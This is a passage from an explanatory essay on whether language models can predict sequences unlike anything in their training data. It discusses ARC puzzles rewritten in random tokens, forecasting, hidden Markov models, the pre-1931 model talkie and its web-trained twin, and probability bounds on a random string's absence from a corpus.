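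This could mean that Chinchilla's success depended on the logs, code and data in its more varied corpus. But Chinchilla 70B also has more than 20,000 times as many weights as the largest of these small models, and it trained on far more text. The models differ in size, amount of data and variety of data, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these mattered.

From Chinchilla 1B to Chinchilla 70B, the rate on images fell from 62.2 to 48.0 per cent. All the Chinchilla models presumably trained on a similar mixture of data, so this improvement probably came from size or longer training. In the Wikipedia models, increasing the size from 800,000 to 3.2 million weights improved the rate on Wikipedia from 21.7 to 17.0 per cent but worsened the rate on speech from 131 to 228 per cent. Because these models trained on one narrow kind of text, this is some evidence that variety in the training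 data matters, but models this small are weak evidence about large ones. A better experiment would be to train a large model without machine-made text.

### Puzzles written in arbitrary tokens

Researchers can make a format unfamiliar by changing the symbols and keeping the pattern. Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, did this with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles about coloured grids. Each puzzle has about three examples of an input grid and its output, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. The researchers wrote the colours as digits, row by row. A much simpler puzzle of this type is

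```
4 1 7, 1 4; 8 2 6, 2 8; 3 9 5, 9 3; 6 0 1,
```

The answer is "0 6", because the rule is to swap the first two digits and drop the third.

OpenAI's text-davinci-003 solved 85 of 800 ARC puzzles, the most of any language model tested, and GPT-4 solved 77. These figures alone are weak evidence of inference, since the puzzles were public before OpenAI trained either model, and Mirchandani and colleagues warn that parts of ARC may have been in the training data.

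The researchers then replaced every digit with a token chosen at random from the model's vocabulary. In their illustration, 8 becomes "falls" and 6 becomes "+#", so the row "8 6 8 6" becomes "falls +# falls +#". They repeated the test with five random sets of tokens, and text-davinci-003 solved 44 puzzles on average.

Very probably no corpus contained the puzzles in this form. A model could conceivably recognise a memorised puzzle behind the new symbols, but it would first have to infer that "falls" had replaced 8, which is itself a fairly abstract inference. The loss of about half the solutions is harder to interpret. Some of the 41 lost solutions may have depended on memory. Other puzzles may have become harder because "falls" and "Chev" have associations that interfere with the pattern, much as GPT-4 wrote "own" when an encoded message contained "owl".

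ARC is also not a strictly non-human test, because people designed its puzzles around ideas that come naturally to them, such as symmetry and counting. Mirchandani and colleagues therefore wrote a program to generate new patterns. It combined up to 31 operations, such as reversing, shifting, swapping and repeating, on sequences of up to 32 tokens. Text-davinci-003 completed 75 per cent of these patterns correctly with ordinary symbols and 58 per cent with random tokens. By the measure E from the earlier comparison of common and rare patterns, changing the symbols removed about 48 per cent of the model's success on ARC, but only 23 per cent of its success on the generated patterns.

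The exact generated patterns were new, so the model can't have memorised them, but many of the operations are common in training data. Web text includes plenty of reversed lists and repeated phrases, and programming lessons often explain such operations with examples. The 58 per cent also includes easy cases. Some patterns used no operation, so the right answer was a copy of the input, and others had only one token. These cases may largely explain why even the weakest model in the test scored 39 per cent with ordinary symbols.

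Models have become much better at ARC since 2023. But people have discussed the puzzles and written similar ones for years, so a recent model's high score is weaker evidence that it can infer an unfamiliar rule, unless the tester changes the symbols and generates new patterns.

### Waves and forecasts

Mirchandani and colleagues also gave models sine waves as lists of whole numbers from 0 to 100. After three or five complete waves, several models continued the series almost perfectly, which they could have done by copying the last wave. Copying doesn't work for a wave that grows, because each peak is higher than any earlier number, and the larger models were better at continuing these too. Training still helped them somewhat, because they had already learned the order of the numbers from 0 to 100.

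Real data give a model more chances to use its memory. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, tested GPT-3 and Llama 2 on 29 datasets from public forecasting collections. The way they wrote the numbers mattered a great deal. GPT-3 divides 42235630 into the tokens 422, 35 and 630, and changing one digit can change all the divisions. The researchers therefore put a space between digits and a comma between values, and left out decimal points. With two decimal places, the series 0.123, 1.23, 12.3 became

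```
1 2 , 1 2 3 , 1 2 3 0
```

Llama 2 already treats each digit as a separate token, and the extra spaces made its forecasts worse.

To make a forecast, the researchers sampled 20 continuations and took the middle value at each step. The language models had the lowest or second-lowest average error on every collection, compared with methods that included neural networks trained on the same series. However, *Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?* (2025) notes in its survey of earlier work that models which only receive a prompt may do worse than models with further training on a specialised task.

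The original tables could well have been in the training data, since they were public. A model can know such a series by date, as GPT-4o's recall of past stock market values shows. Gruver and colleagues made recitation harder by rescaling the numbers before testing. For example, their series of Australian wine sales contains the values 151 and 167. If these are divided by 267, they become 0.57 and 0.63, so a model that had memorised the original table would also have to rescale the values it remembered. The researchers also report good results on datasets that could not have been in the training data.

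So memorisation probably doesn't explain most of this success. The researchers argue that language models are biased towards simple, repetitive sequences, and that many real series are simple and repetitive. This explanation doesn't involve unfamiliar rules either. Monthly wine sales, for example, have a yearly cycle, so repeating last year's figures with a small adjustment gives a good forecast. Generic habits explain success at forecasting more easily than success on the other tests.

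### Sequences from hidden states

Random processes are a better test, because researchers can create new ones and calculate how well the best possible predictor would do. One example is a hidden Markov model. At each step, its current state produces a symbol with certain probabilities, and the model may then move to another state. An observer sees only the symbols, not the states.

Suppose someone has two coins, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that lands tails 90 per cent of the time, and switches coins after a tenth of the tosses, at random. After a long run of heads, a single tail could be an unlucky toss or the first sign of a switch. A second tail makes a switch much more likely. If we know all the probabilities, we can calculate the best prediction for the next toss and compare it with a prediction from the last toss alone:

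| Tosses so far | Best prediction of heads | Prediction from last toss |
|---|---|---|
| A long run of heads | 81% | 76% |
| The same, then one tail | 48% | 24% |
| The same, then two tails | 24% | 24% |

A language model has a harder task, because it must also learn from the sequence what the probabilities are.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, tested open models from the Qwen and Llama families on 234 such processes, with 2 to 64 states. They drew 4,096 sequences of 2,048 symbols from each process. They compared the models with a method that is given the true probabilities and finds the most likely path through the hidden states. This method relies on a single path, so it isn't exactly the best possible predictor, but it should usually be close.

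The language models came within 2.5 percentage points of this standard on many of the processes. They did so with fewer symbols than Baum–Welch, the usual statistical method for estimating such processes. They also outperformed small neural networks trained from scratch on each sequence.

The models did worse when the process was nearly random or when its hidden state changed slowly. The researchers controlled the speed with a number called λ₂, roughly the fraction of the hidden state's influence that remains after each step. After ten steps, about 0.1 per cent remains if λ₂ is 0.5, and about 90 per cent if it is 0.99. At 0.99, the best predictor therefore has to combine evidence from a long stretch of symbols. The method that knew the true probabilities also needed more symbols to reach its best accuracy in such cases.

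Training data is very unlikely to have contained these sequences. If each symbol has even one bit of randomness, the first hundred symbols have about 2¹⁰⁰ likely outcomes. The format was more familiar, since the researchers wrote the symbols as capital letters, which also appear in DNA strings and multiple-choice answer keys. But when they used digits or punctuation marks instead, the model they tested reached similar accuracy by the end.

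The training data still seems to have affected the results. When a process tended to repeat the same letter many times, the model did unusually badly at the start. Dai and colleagues suggest that developers had filtered strings such as "AAAAA" out of the training data, so the model had few examples of this very simple pattern to learn from.

The researchers also tested language models on records of animal behaviour. In one experiment, mice saw an image on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to choose a side. After more than 1,000 trials, a language model predicted the choices of seven mice with 86.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.2 per cent for a model that neuroscientists designed for the task. In another experiment, rats saw no image and had to learn from rewards that changed over time. There, the language model improved very little with more data and did much worse than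 a specialised program.

### What the models do with a hidden process

A model can reach near-optimal accuracy without inferring the hidden process. In the coin example, a predictor using only the last four tosses can match every figure in the "best prediction" column to the nearest per cent. The 2025 study also found that a short memory was nearly as good as a complete one for processes that change quickly.

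In a follow-up, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which method the language models use. They compared 12 open language models with several known algorithms on 75 hidden Markov models, each with four hidden states. No algorithm matched the language models in every case, but the results ruled out Baum–Welch. They then examined the internal activity of one language model, Qwen-3-1.7B, as it processed the sequences.

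For each candidate algorithm, the researchers calculated the quantities it would use at each step and looked for signs of them in the model's activity. Because a model can contain information that it doesn't use, they also tested whether the model used each quantity. They ran the model on one sequence and replaced part of its activity with activity from another. If the prediction changed to what the algorithm would predict for the second sequence, the model was probably using that quantity.

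They compared two kinds of process. In the first, the last symbol almost reveals the hidden state. As expected, changing the activity that matched a simple rule based on the last symbol changed the model's predictions. In the second, the state changes slowly and the symbols are noisy, so a good predictor must combine many of them. Here the same change had almost no effect. The largest effect came from changing the activity that matched a weighted combination of the last four symbols, with weights that the algorithm learns as it processes the sequence.

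The researchers conclude that language models use approximations based on a limited window of recent symbols, even where combining evidence over a longer stretch would give a lower loss. All 12 models had 8 billion weights or fewer, and most of the detailed evidence comes from one of the smaller models. Larger models might use longer windows or a different method. The researchers' tools could also have missed quantities that the model stores in a more complicated way.

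### Generic habits or inference of a new rule

Models may have achieved all these results with a few general habits learned from many kinds of text, such as copying, predicting gradual change and counting what usually follows what. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives a good reason to expect this. People often write several items in a row with the same pattern, as in lists and tables, so the most likely continuation is often whatever completes the pattern. The essay's example uses invented words, which shows that a pattern can be common even when the words are new.

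Generic habits explain the forecasts well, and most of the sine waves. They can also explain much of the compression of images and speech, if Chinchilla counted which characters tend to follow which. They are worst at explaining text-davinci-003's score on ARC with random tokens. Copying the input rarely gives the right output grid, and symbols such as "falls" and "+#" can't change gradually. The model still solved about 44 puzzles, each of which required a fully correct output. A model that can choose the right operation from three examples and apply it to arbitrary symbols is doing much of what the general-prediction account claims, even if rotating, swapping and filling in gaps are counted as habits because people write about them.

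On the other reading, language models infer the unfamiliar rule behind a sequence. The results on slow, noisy hidden Markov models are the hardest to explain this way. The rule was simple and the sequences ran to thousands of symbols, yet the evidence suggests that the language models relied on a window of recent symbols when a better method was available. The fall from 85 to 44 puzzles is also hard to explain, because changing the symbols leaves every rule the same. Random tokens may be harder for a language model to work with, but that wouldn't explain the results on hidden Markov models, whose sequences were written in capital letters.

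The evidence fits a mixture of the two fairly well. Models probably learned how to weigh recent symbols in training, since this is useful on almost any text, but they had to use the prompt to find the weights that suited a particular process, because the researchers had only just created it. The corpus-imitation account can explain this only if any sequence in which recent symbols help to predict the next counts as a familiar kind of pattern. That description covers nearly every predictable sequence a tester is likely to use.

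## What can models do when machine-made text is kept out of their training?

The most direct way to find out whether exposure to machine-made text explains a model's success is to train two models, leave that text out of one, and compare them. This requires control of the training text. Searching a corpus after training gives weaker evidence, because a search for one string won't find the same pattern in another encoding, and it can't show how the model would have done without the material. Outsiders can also rarely search a commercial model's corpus.

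The earlier example with invented probabilities roughly shows how much controlling the corpus helps. A one-in-ten chance that the corpus contained the pattern lowered the likelihood ratio from 9 to about 5. If doing so reduces that chance to one in a hundred, the ratio is about 8.

Removing machine-made text from a web corpus is difficult because the usual filters miss many log lines, short encoded strings and program-generated sentences. Selecting text by date is simpler. Nothing printed in 1930 can contain JSON, Python or web server output, so a developer who uses only old text excludes all of these without having to recognise them.

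### talkie and its modern twin

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They stopped at the end of 1930 because later works are still under copyright in the United States.

They also trained a twin model with the same architecture on FineWeb, a large collection of modern web text, using the same amount of computation. The project's list of models, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, includes the twin so that other researchers can make controlled comparisons.

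One of the tests Levine and colleagues used was HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. Each problem gives the beginning of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. They put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct. They tested pairs of models of increasing scale, one trained on old text and the other on the web.

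The models trained on old text did far worse than those trained on the web, which contains a lot of code. The old-text models improved slowly but steadily with scale. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt.

Allowing 100 attempts makes this a generous test. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once is

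1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

A model that succeeds on only 1 per cent of attempts therefore has a 63 per cent chance of getting credit for the problem.

The most interesting success involved a shift cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. The main part of the encoder is

```
chr(((ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a"))
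```

Here "ord" turns a letter into a number, "chr" turns a number back into a letter, and "% 26" returns to the start of the alphabet after z. The model copied this line and correctly changed "+ 5" to "- 5". Levine and colleagues write that the success suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But the model had 100 attempts, and a model that copied the line with occasional random changes would sometimes replace the plus with a minus. One could test this explanation by counting how often the minus sign appeared compared with other changes, and by checking whether it appeared as often when the prompt asked for a second encoder.

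People write most Python, so it is not strictly a non-human sequence. The test is still relevant because talkie's corpus should have contained no programs. The corpus-imitation account predicts the large gap, and the few successes are so close to copying that they are only weak evidence against that account.

The web text mattered less on other tasks. Talkie did about as well as its twin on numeracy and basic language understanding, but worse on general knowledge. Removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. The numeracy result shows that a model can learn basic numeracy without web data, but not that it can do so without practice, since old books contain plenty of arithmetic.

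### What happened when talkie practised programming

ricdomolm, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has since trained talkie on code. *talkie-1930-coder* reports that the training used 100,000 step-by-step records of an AI system working on software problems. Over five runs, the trained model solved an average of 4.5 per cent of 446 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a test set drawn from real software projects.

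After the same training, the modern twin scored 5.8 per cent over three runs, ricdomolm reports in *talkie-web-coder*. It solved 23 problems in two runs and 31 in the other, while talkie solved between 16 and 23. With so few runs, chance could explain the difference.

Once talkie had trained on code, its score could not measure how well it handles patterns absent from its training. The comparison does suggest that a model can make up for much of its lack of code fairly quickly. However, both models failed more than 94 per cent of the problems, so the test may have been too hard to reveal a real difference between them.

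### Later text that slipped in

Filtering by date works only if the dates are right. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion weights could say who was American president in 1936 and name some of the laws he signed. The 13-billion version has some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had used a program to find and remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. They mention wrong catalogue dates, and modern introductions and footnotes in old books, as possible causes.

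Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe two such leaks in *A Language Model from 1913*. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. Yet it gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic, and an earlier version described the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced the leaks to two series from which they probably came: one on mineral resources that began in 1882, and the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. For some series, the catalogue gave only the year of the first volume, so much later volumes passed the date filter.

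To measure leaks more broadly, Luo and colleagues asked several historical models about 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines. The table shows how often an answer added correct information that wasn't in the question. It uses the chat version of each model that had one, and the better of TypewriterLM's two chat versions.

| Model | Weights | Newest intended text | Events before cutoff | Events after cutoff |
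|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 20.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The low rates in the last column are partly due to poor recall. TimeCapsuleLLM could recall almost nothing about its own period, so it would probably have failed these questions even if its corpus had contained a lot of modern text.

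Questions about events also miss the leaks that matter most for tests with non-human sequences. A scientific journal that began in 1880 may have printed computer programs or their output in 1970, and a model could learn from those pages without being able to answer any question about history.

Chat versions have a further problem, because developers often use modern models to train them. Levine and colleagues trained talkie's chat version partly on its conversations with Claude, and they acknowledge that feedback from modern AI affected its behaviour. The base version, which did not have that training, is better for tests of unfamiliar patterns.

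### Scanning errors and printed tables

Old text can contain machine-made sequences even when every date is correct, because a program has to convert images of the pages into characters, and it makes mistakes. Levine and colleagues print part of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* as talkie received it, with "everything" spelled "everytliinff". The same error, "li" in place of "h", appears in the name Dorothy. Software introduced these errors into L. Frank Baum's text, and a model can learn the substitution like any other regularity.

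Such errors also slow learning. In controlled experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70 per cent. Levine and colleagues suspect that talkie does worse than its twin on some tests partly because of poor transcription and partly because old books cover different subjects. The lack of machine-made text therefore can't explain the whole gap between the two models.

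Scanned books also contain modern notices. Luo and colleagues report that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still writes "Digitized by Google". They removed web addresses, fragments of web page code, catalogue numbers and library stamps from their own corpus.

Old books and newspapers also printed non-human sequences deliberately. Newspapers had price lists and tide tables, and reference books had tables of logarithms. For example, the logarithms of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02, 2.03 and 2.04 are

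```
0.3010  0.3032  0.3054  0.3075  0.3096
```

Arithmetic determines every digit, and each number is 0.0021 or 0.0022 larger than the one before. A model could learn from such tables that numbers in a series tend to change gradually, and learning this pattern may explain much of Chinchilla's success at compressing photographs. Some tide tables were literally machine-made. By the late 1880s, the American government was calculating its own with a mechanical device that added together the separate rhythms of the tide.

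It is hard to say how many of these tables reached the models. Luo and colleagues discarded badly scanned books, very short paragraphs and passages with a high proportion of symbols or capital letters, which probably removed many tables. Talkie's developers did not release their corpus with the model, but Levine said they would do their best to share the data or the scripts to reproduce it (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing talkie*).

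Training only on pre-1931 text therefore rules out some kinds of sequence much more reliably than others. Base64, UUIDs and strings of DNA letters did not yet exist, so they could appear in the corpus only if later text leaked in. Series of numbers that rise smoothly or follow a daily cycle were already common in print.

### Historical models in other periods and languages

Developers have also trained models with other cutoffs. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish from before 1918 and reports that the Ranke-4B family has cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese. If several of these models succeeded on the same non-human test, a leak in any one corpus would be a less plausible explanation.

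Other model families include a separate model for each yearly training cutoff over the past few decades. Researchers built them mainly to prevent financial forecasts from using knowledge of the future. They are less useful for testing what models can do without non-human sequences in their training, because text from before a 2011 cutoff, for example, can still contain logs, code and data files.

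Comparisons between historical and modern models can also depend on the style of the test. Luo and colleagues used a modern language model to rewrite questions about everyday activities, such as cooking and fishing, in older English. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36 to 40 per cent, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66 to 54 per cent. Non-human sequences largely avoid this problem, since a string of arbitrary symbols isn't written in either style.

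### Small models that never trained on images or sound

Old books differ from web pages in many ways, so comparing talkie with its twin can't isolate the effect of one kind of data. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, made a cleaner comparison with much smaller models. They assembled seven training sets of 165 GB each. Three contained a single type of data (text, images or audio), three contained equal amounts of two types, and one contained equal amounts of all three.

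They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on the raw bytes. They then fixed the weights and had each model compress 1 GB of text, 1 GB of images and 1 GB of audio, all from sources that were not in the training data. Their score counts the size of the model as well:

compression ratio = (size of compressed data + size of model) / size of original data.

The largest model took up 40.3 MB, so this adds at most 4 percentage points.

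The models did well on types of data they had trained on. At best, they compressed audio to 49 per cent of its original size, compared with 54 per cent for the standard format FLAC. They generally failed to beat standard compressors on types that the researchers had left out of training. This is fairly strong evidence for corpus imitation in models of this size, because the researchers chose what each model trained on.

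Training on a second type of data did not help with the first. A model trained on 33 GB of text compressed text better than one trained on 82.5 GB of text plus 82.5 GB of images or audio. The researchers found little sign that what a model learned from one type of data helped it with another.

The study also makes it less likely that the earlier Wikipedia-only compressors failed on images and sound because they had trained on too little text. The new models trained on far more text and still transferred poorly.

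The result may not apply to large models. At two bytes per weight, the biggest model in the study had about 20 million weights, and Chinchilla 70B has about 3,500 times as many. A small model may need all of its capacity for the data it trains on, leaving little for general methods of learning from the prompt. The models in the study also usually processed only 4,096 bytes at a time, about half a per cent of a 786,432-byte colour image.

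Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues limit their conclusions to the model sizes and data they studied, and they point out that large language models do transfer to images and audio. But those models also trained on web text that included code and probably data files, so that exposure, rather than size, could explain the transfer.

Talkie could help separate the two, because it is fairly large and its corpus should have contained no code or data files. Levine and colleagues report no test on pixels or sound samples, but anyone can download talkie and its twin and repeat the Chinchilla experiment on them. If talkie compressed photographs nearly as well as its twin, code and data files from the web could not be the main reason for the twin's success.

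Researchers can also withhold a single number rather than a whole type of data. *Nothing from Something* (2026) withheld zero when training small models on arithmetic, then measured how quickly the models learned zero. Models first trained on language learned it faster. The paper raises the possibility that they were using what they had learned about words such as "nothing", which would be a transfer from human text to arithmetic.

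### Training on cellular automata before chess

The opposite experiment is to train a model on artificial sequences and test it on data from people. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, used elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule gives a result for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1:

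```
0001000
0010100
0100010
1010101
```

The researchers trained a separate network with a modified GPT-2 architecture on the output of each rule they studied. They then froze the inner layers and trained only the input and output layers on two kinds of grid puzzle and on predicting the next move in chess games between strong players.

Networks trained on more complex rules generally learned the puzzles faster and predicted chess moves better. Rules that quickly produced uniform or repeating patterns were less useful, as were some of the most chaotic rules. The researchers suggest that the most useful training sequences are hard to predict but still have some structure.

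The networks were not trained on any human games or puzzles before the second stage, so their inner layers must have learned something more generally useful. But the second stage trained the outer layers on thousands of examples. The experiment therefore shows that artificial sequences are good preparation for learning a new pattern through further training, but it is much weaker evidence about inferring one from a prompt.

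### Predicting real data after training on random programs

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, tested prediction without that second stage. He passed randomly generated characters through neural networks with random weights. The networks added no information but produced patterns, such as certain characters recurring. He trained a transformer on the results, then measured its loss on six simple datasets it had not trained on.

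The theory behind this method explains how one predictor can do well on many different generators. Suppose we choose a generator c from some collection with probability p(c), and it produces the sequence x with probability p_c(x). The overall probability of x is

m(x) = Σ p(c) p_c(x).

This sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. For every generator c in the collection, it follows that

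−log₂ m(x) ≤ −log₂ p_c(x) + log₂(1 / p(c)).

The left side is the total loss of a predictor that uses the mixture m. The right side is the loss of a predictor that uses the true generator's probabilities, plus a constant. With 1,024 equally likely generators, the constant is at most 10 bits for the whole sequence, or 0.005 bits per symbol over 2,000 symbols. A predictor can therefore approach the best possible loss without information about which generator produced the sequence.

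The guarantee applies to an exact calculation of the mixture, which a trained network can only approximate. The fixed penalty can also be very large for a generator that has an extremely low probability in the collection.

Bloem's models did better than chance, which is 8 bits per character, on all six datasets, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Beating chance is easy on many kinds of data. English text uses fewer than 100 of the 256 possible characters, so a model could get below 6.7 bits just by ruling out the ones that never appear. A Markov model, which counts what has followed the last few characters in the same sequence, is harder to beat. Bloem's models beat it on some datasets but not on others, including some for which he knew a better method existed. Generic habits could explain much of this performance, as they could for the models trained on human text.

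*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) develops the same idea. It describes a model that trains only on artificial languages, with a new language for every training sequence. Memorising one language doesn't help with the next, so the model can reduce its loss only by learning to infer each language from the tokens so far. In the ideal case, it averages the predictions of different languages, giving more weight to those that explain these tokens well.

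The choice of artificial data strongly affects what a model learns. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) compares fixed sources with a generator that changes during training. A model trained on the changing generator's output could look up pairs, reverse strings and track nested structures from examples in the prompt. A model trained on a fixed approximation to a universal mixture showed little sign of these abilities. This is consistent with Bloem's results, because a model can reduce its average loss by counting characters without being able to reverse a string.

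### Artificial sequences as preparation for text and code

Artificial data can also make later training on text more effective. In *PRECOCIAL* (2026), researchers trained models on the output of computer programs and then on ordinary text or code. On four collections of text and code, these models had an average perplexity about 0.49 lower than models that skipped the first stage. Each model had only 690,000 weights, so the benefit may be different for large ones.

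Human text also had some influence on the first stage, because the researchers chose the programs that generated its sequences partly by how much they helped models predict human writing. They trained models on each candidate program's output and then checked how well those models learned the target data.

*Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) trained a model with 59.5 million weights on step-by-step records of random programs in a small language called MicroPy. The model then reproduced the steps of human-written programs with 100 per cent accuracy, including some with records 60 times as long as any in its training. The model discarded intermediate work it no longer needed, and the tests stayed within the amount of text it could process at once.

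The new programs barely overlapped with the training programs, so memorisation can't explain this result. But the model had practised every operation in the language, and each program stated which ones to carry out. Talkie's task was harder in that respect, because it had to work out the rules of Python from a few examples.

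## What does it mean for a sequence to be absent from the training data?

Talkie's corpus should contain no Python, but it probably contains tables of logarithms, which list steadily rising numbers. Whether a steadily rising series in a test is new to talkie therefore depends on what counts as the same sequence, since the series might differ from every printed table and still follow the same pattern.

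### Five degrees of absence

Take this string, which comes from an invented rule:

```
12 40 42 39 30 73 67 69 61 27
```

To get each number from the third onwards, multiply the number before it by five, add three times the one before that, and take the remainder after division by 97. For example, 5 × 40 + 3 × 12 = 236, which leaves a remainder of 42. Suppose the test string continues to 100 numbers. A tester who claims that it was absent from a corpus could mean any of five things:

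| Degree of absence | What the corpus must not contain | What it could still contain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string | These 100 numbers in this order and notation | The same string with one misprint |
| Near-copies | Any version with only a few numbers changed | The same rule's output from other starting numbers |
| Format | Lists of two-digit numbers with spaces between them | The same rule's output in another notation |
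| Generator | This rule's output in any notation | Output of the same kind of rule with other multipliers |
| Family | Output of any rule that adds multiples of earlier numbers and takes a remainder | Other arithmetic, and habits such as copying |

The format of this string is certainly present in a modern corpus, since people post many lists of two-digit numbers. Its family is present too. The remainders of the Lucas numbers after division by 7 belong to it, with both multipliers equal to one, and many programming lessons describe similar random-number generators. The generator with multipliers of five and three may well be absent, but nobody can be sure just by looking at it.

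The degrees of absence can't all be ranked in a single order. If the whole family is absent, so is every generator in it, but format and generator can vary separately. Mirchandani and colleagues rewrote grid puzzles in random tokens, which made the format unfamiliar without changing the rules. A tester could also do the reverse and write the output of an unfamiliar rule as ordinary numbers.

A corpus can also contain text about a sequence without containing the sequence. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list, and that a developer later removed every excerpt of her books from a corpus. A model trained on that corpus would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne" in those passages, because reviews and encyclopedia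 articles use the name. Similarly, a corpus without a particular number sequence may still contain a program that computes it or a textbook page that explains its rule. A tester who claims that a generator is absent should specify whether descriptions of it are absent too.

### How many random bits guarantee absence?

For the exact string, there is a guarantee that requires no access to the corpus. Suppose a tester draws a string at random from 2ᵏ equally likely strings of the same length, and the draw has no influence on the corpus or the corpus on the draw. Any copy in the corpus must start at some position. A corpus of N characters has at most N starting positions, so it contains at most N different strings of that length. The probability that the tester drew one of them is therefore

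P ≤ N / 2ᵏ.

This holds whatever the corpus contains, even if it held as many of the possible strings as would fit. For 15 trillion tokens at about four characters each, N is 6 × 10¹³.

The same argument covers near-copies. If a tester considers V strings too close to a given string, counting the string itself, each position in the corpus rules out at most V strings, and the bound becomes NV / 2ᵏ. Suppose the strings have 16 hexadecimal digits (64 bits) and the tester rejects any that differ in two digits or fewer. There is one exact match, 16 × 15 = 240 strings with one digit changed, and 120 × 15² = 27,000 with two changed, so V is 27,241.

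| Random bits | Chance that the exact string is present | Chance that a copy with up to two changed digits is present |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| 64 | At most 3 in a million | At most 9% |
| 128 | At most 2 × 10⁻²⁵ | At most 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |

At 40 bits, the formula gives 55, which doesn't limit a probability because no probability exceeds 1. The bound drops below 1 only at about 46 bits. Larger corpora make little difference, because one extra random bit makes up for a doubling of the corpus. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, mention training runs for Llama 4 that used 30 trillion tokens, twice the figure here.

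Whether a string is chosen uniformly and independently of the corpus matters more than the size of the corpus. A person who makes up "random" characters doesn't choose them uniformly, and a string that someone posts online before the developer collects the corpus is no longer independent of it.

Zhang and colleagues use a closely related bound for the opposite purpose, to prove that a developer did train on a text. In their example, a news site adds a random nine-digit identifier to each article. If a model never trained on an article, the chance that it ranks the real identifier among its top k of the billion possible identifiers is at most k / 10⁹. Such a model would therefore rank the real identifier in its top ten million at most 1 per cent of the time.

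Nine digits amount to only 30 bits, so the same digits could easily appear elsewhere in the corpus. The bound still holds, because those appearances wouldn't indicate which nine digits belong in this article. A random draw can therefore protect a test against recall even when it can't guarantee that the string is absent.

### Why a random string makes a useless test

The randomness that keeps a string out of the corpus also keeps any model from predicting it. A model has a total probability of 1 to divide among all strings of k bits, so it can give a probability of 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁻ᶜ⁾ or more to at most 2ᵏ⁻ᶜ of them. A random k-bit string has at most a 2⁻ᶜ chance of being one of these. For a string of 128 random bits, with c = 20, the chance that a model's total loss is 108 bits or less is below one in a million, however good the model is. This is why none of the compressors that Delétang and colleagues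 tested made random bytes smaller.

The numbers produced by the rule above have the opposite problem. The two multipliers and two starting numbers can each take 97 values, from 0 to 96, so there are only 97⁴ possible strings, or about 89 million (26 bits). A file listing the first 100 numbers of every string would take up 27 GB, or 0.04 per cent of the corpus. Probably nobody has posted such a file, but the counting bound can't rule that out. Making the strings longer doesn't help, because the first four numbers almost always determine both multipliers and therefore everything that follows.

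For the same reason, the string is easy to predict. A predictor given the family has a loss of about 6.6 bits on each of the first four numbers and almost none on the other 96.

A tester can get both properties by choosing the rule at random. If each number depends on the previous eight, the tester draws eight multipliers and eight starting numbers, which together give about 106 random bits. The chance that the exact string is in the corpus is then at most about 10⁻¹⁸. Even a predictor that uses the correct family of rules must incur about 106 bits of loss over the first 16 numbers, but it can then predict the rest of the sequence, however long it is.

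This makes the particular string new, and almost certainly the multipliers too, but not the family. However many multipliers the tester draws, the rule still adds multiples of earlier numbers and takes a remainder, and a model could have learned to solve problems of that kind from its corpus. An unfamiliar family requires a different construction, and no number of random bits can show that the result is unfamiliar.

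### Few rules are short

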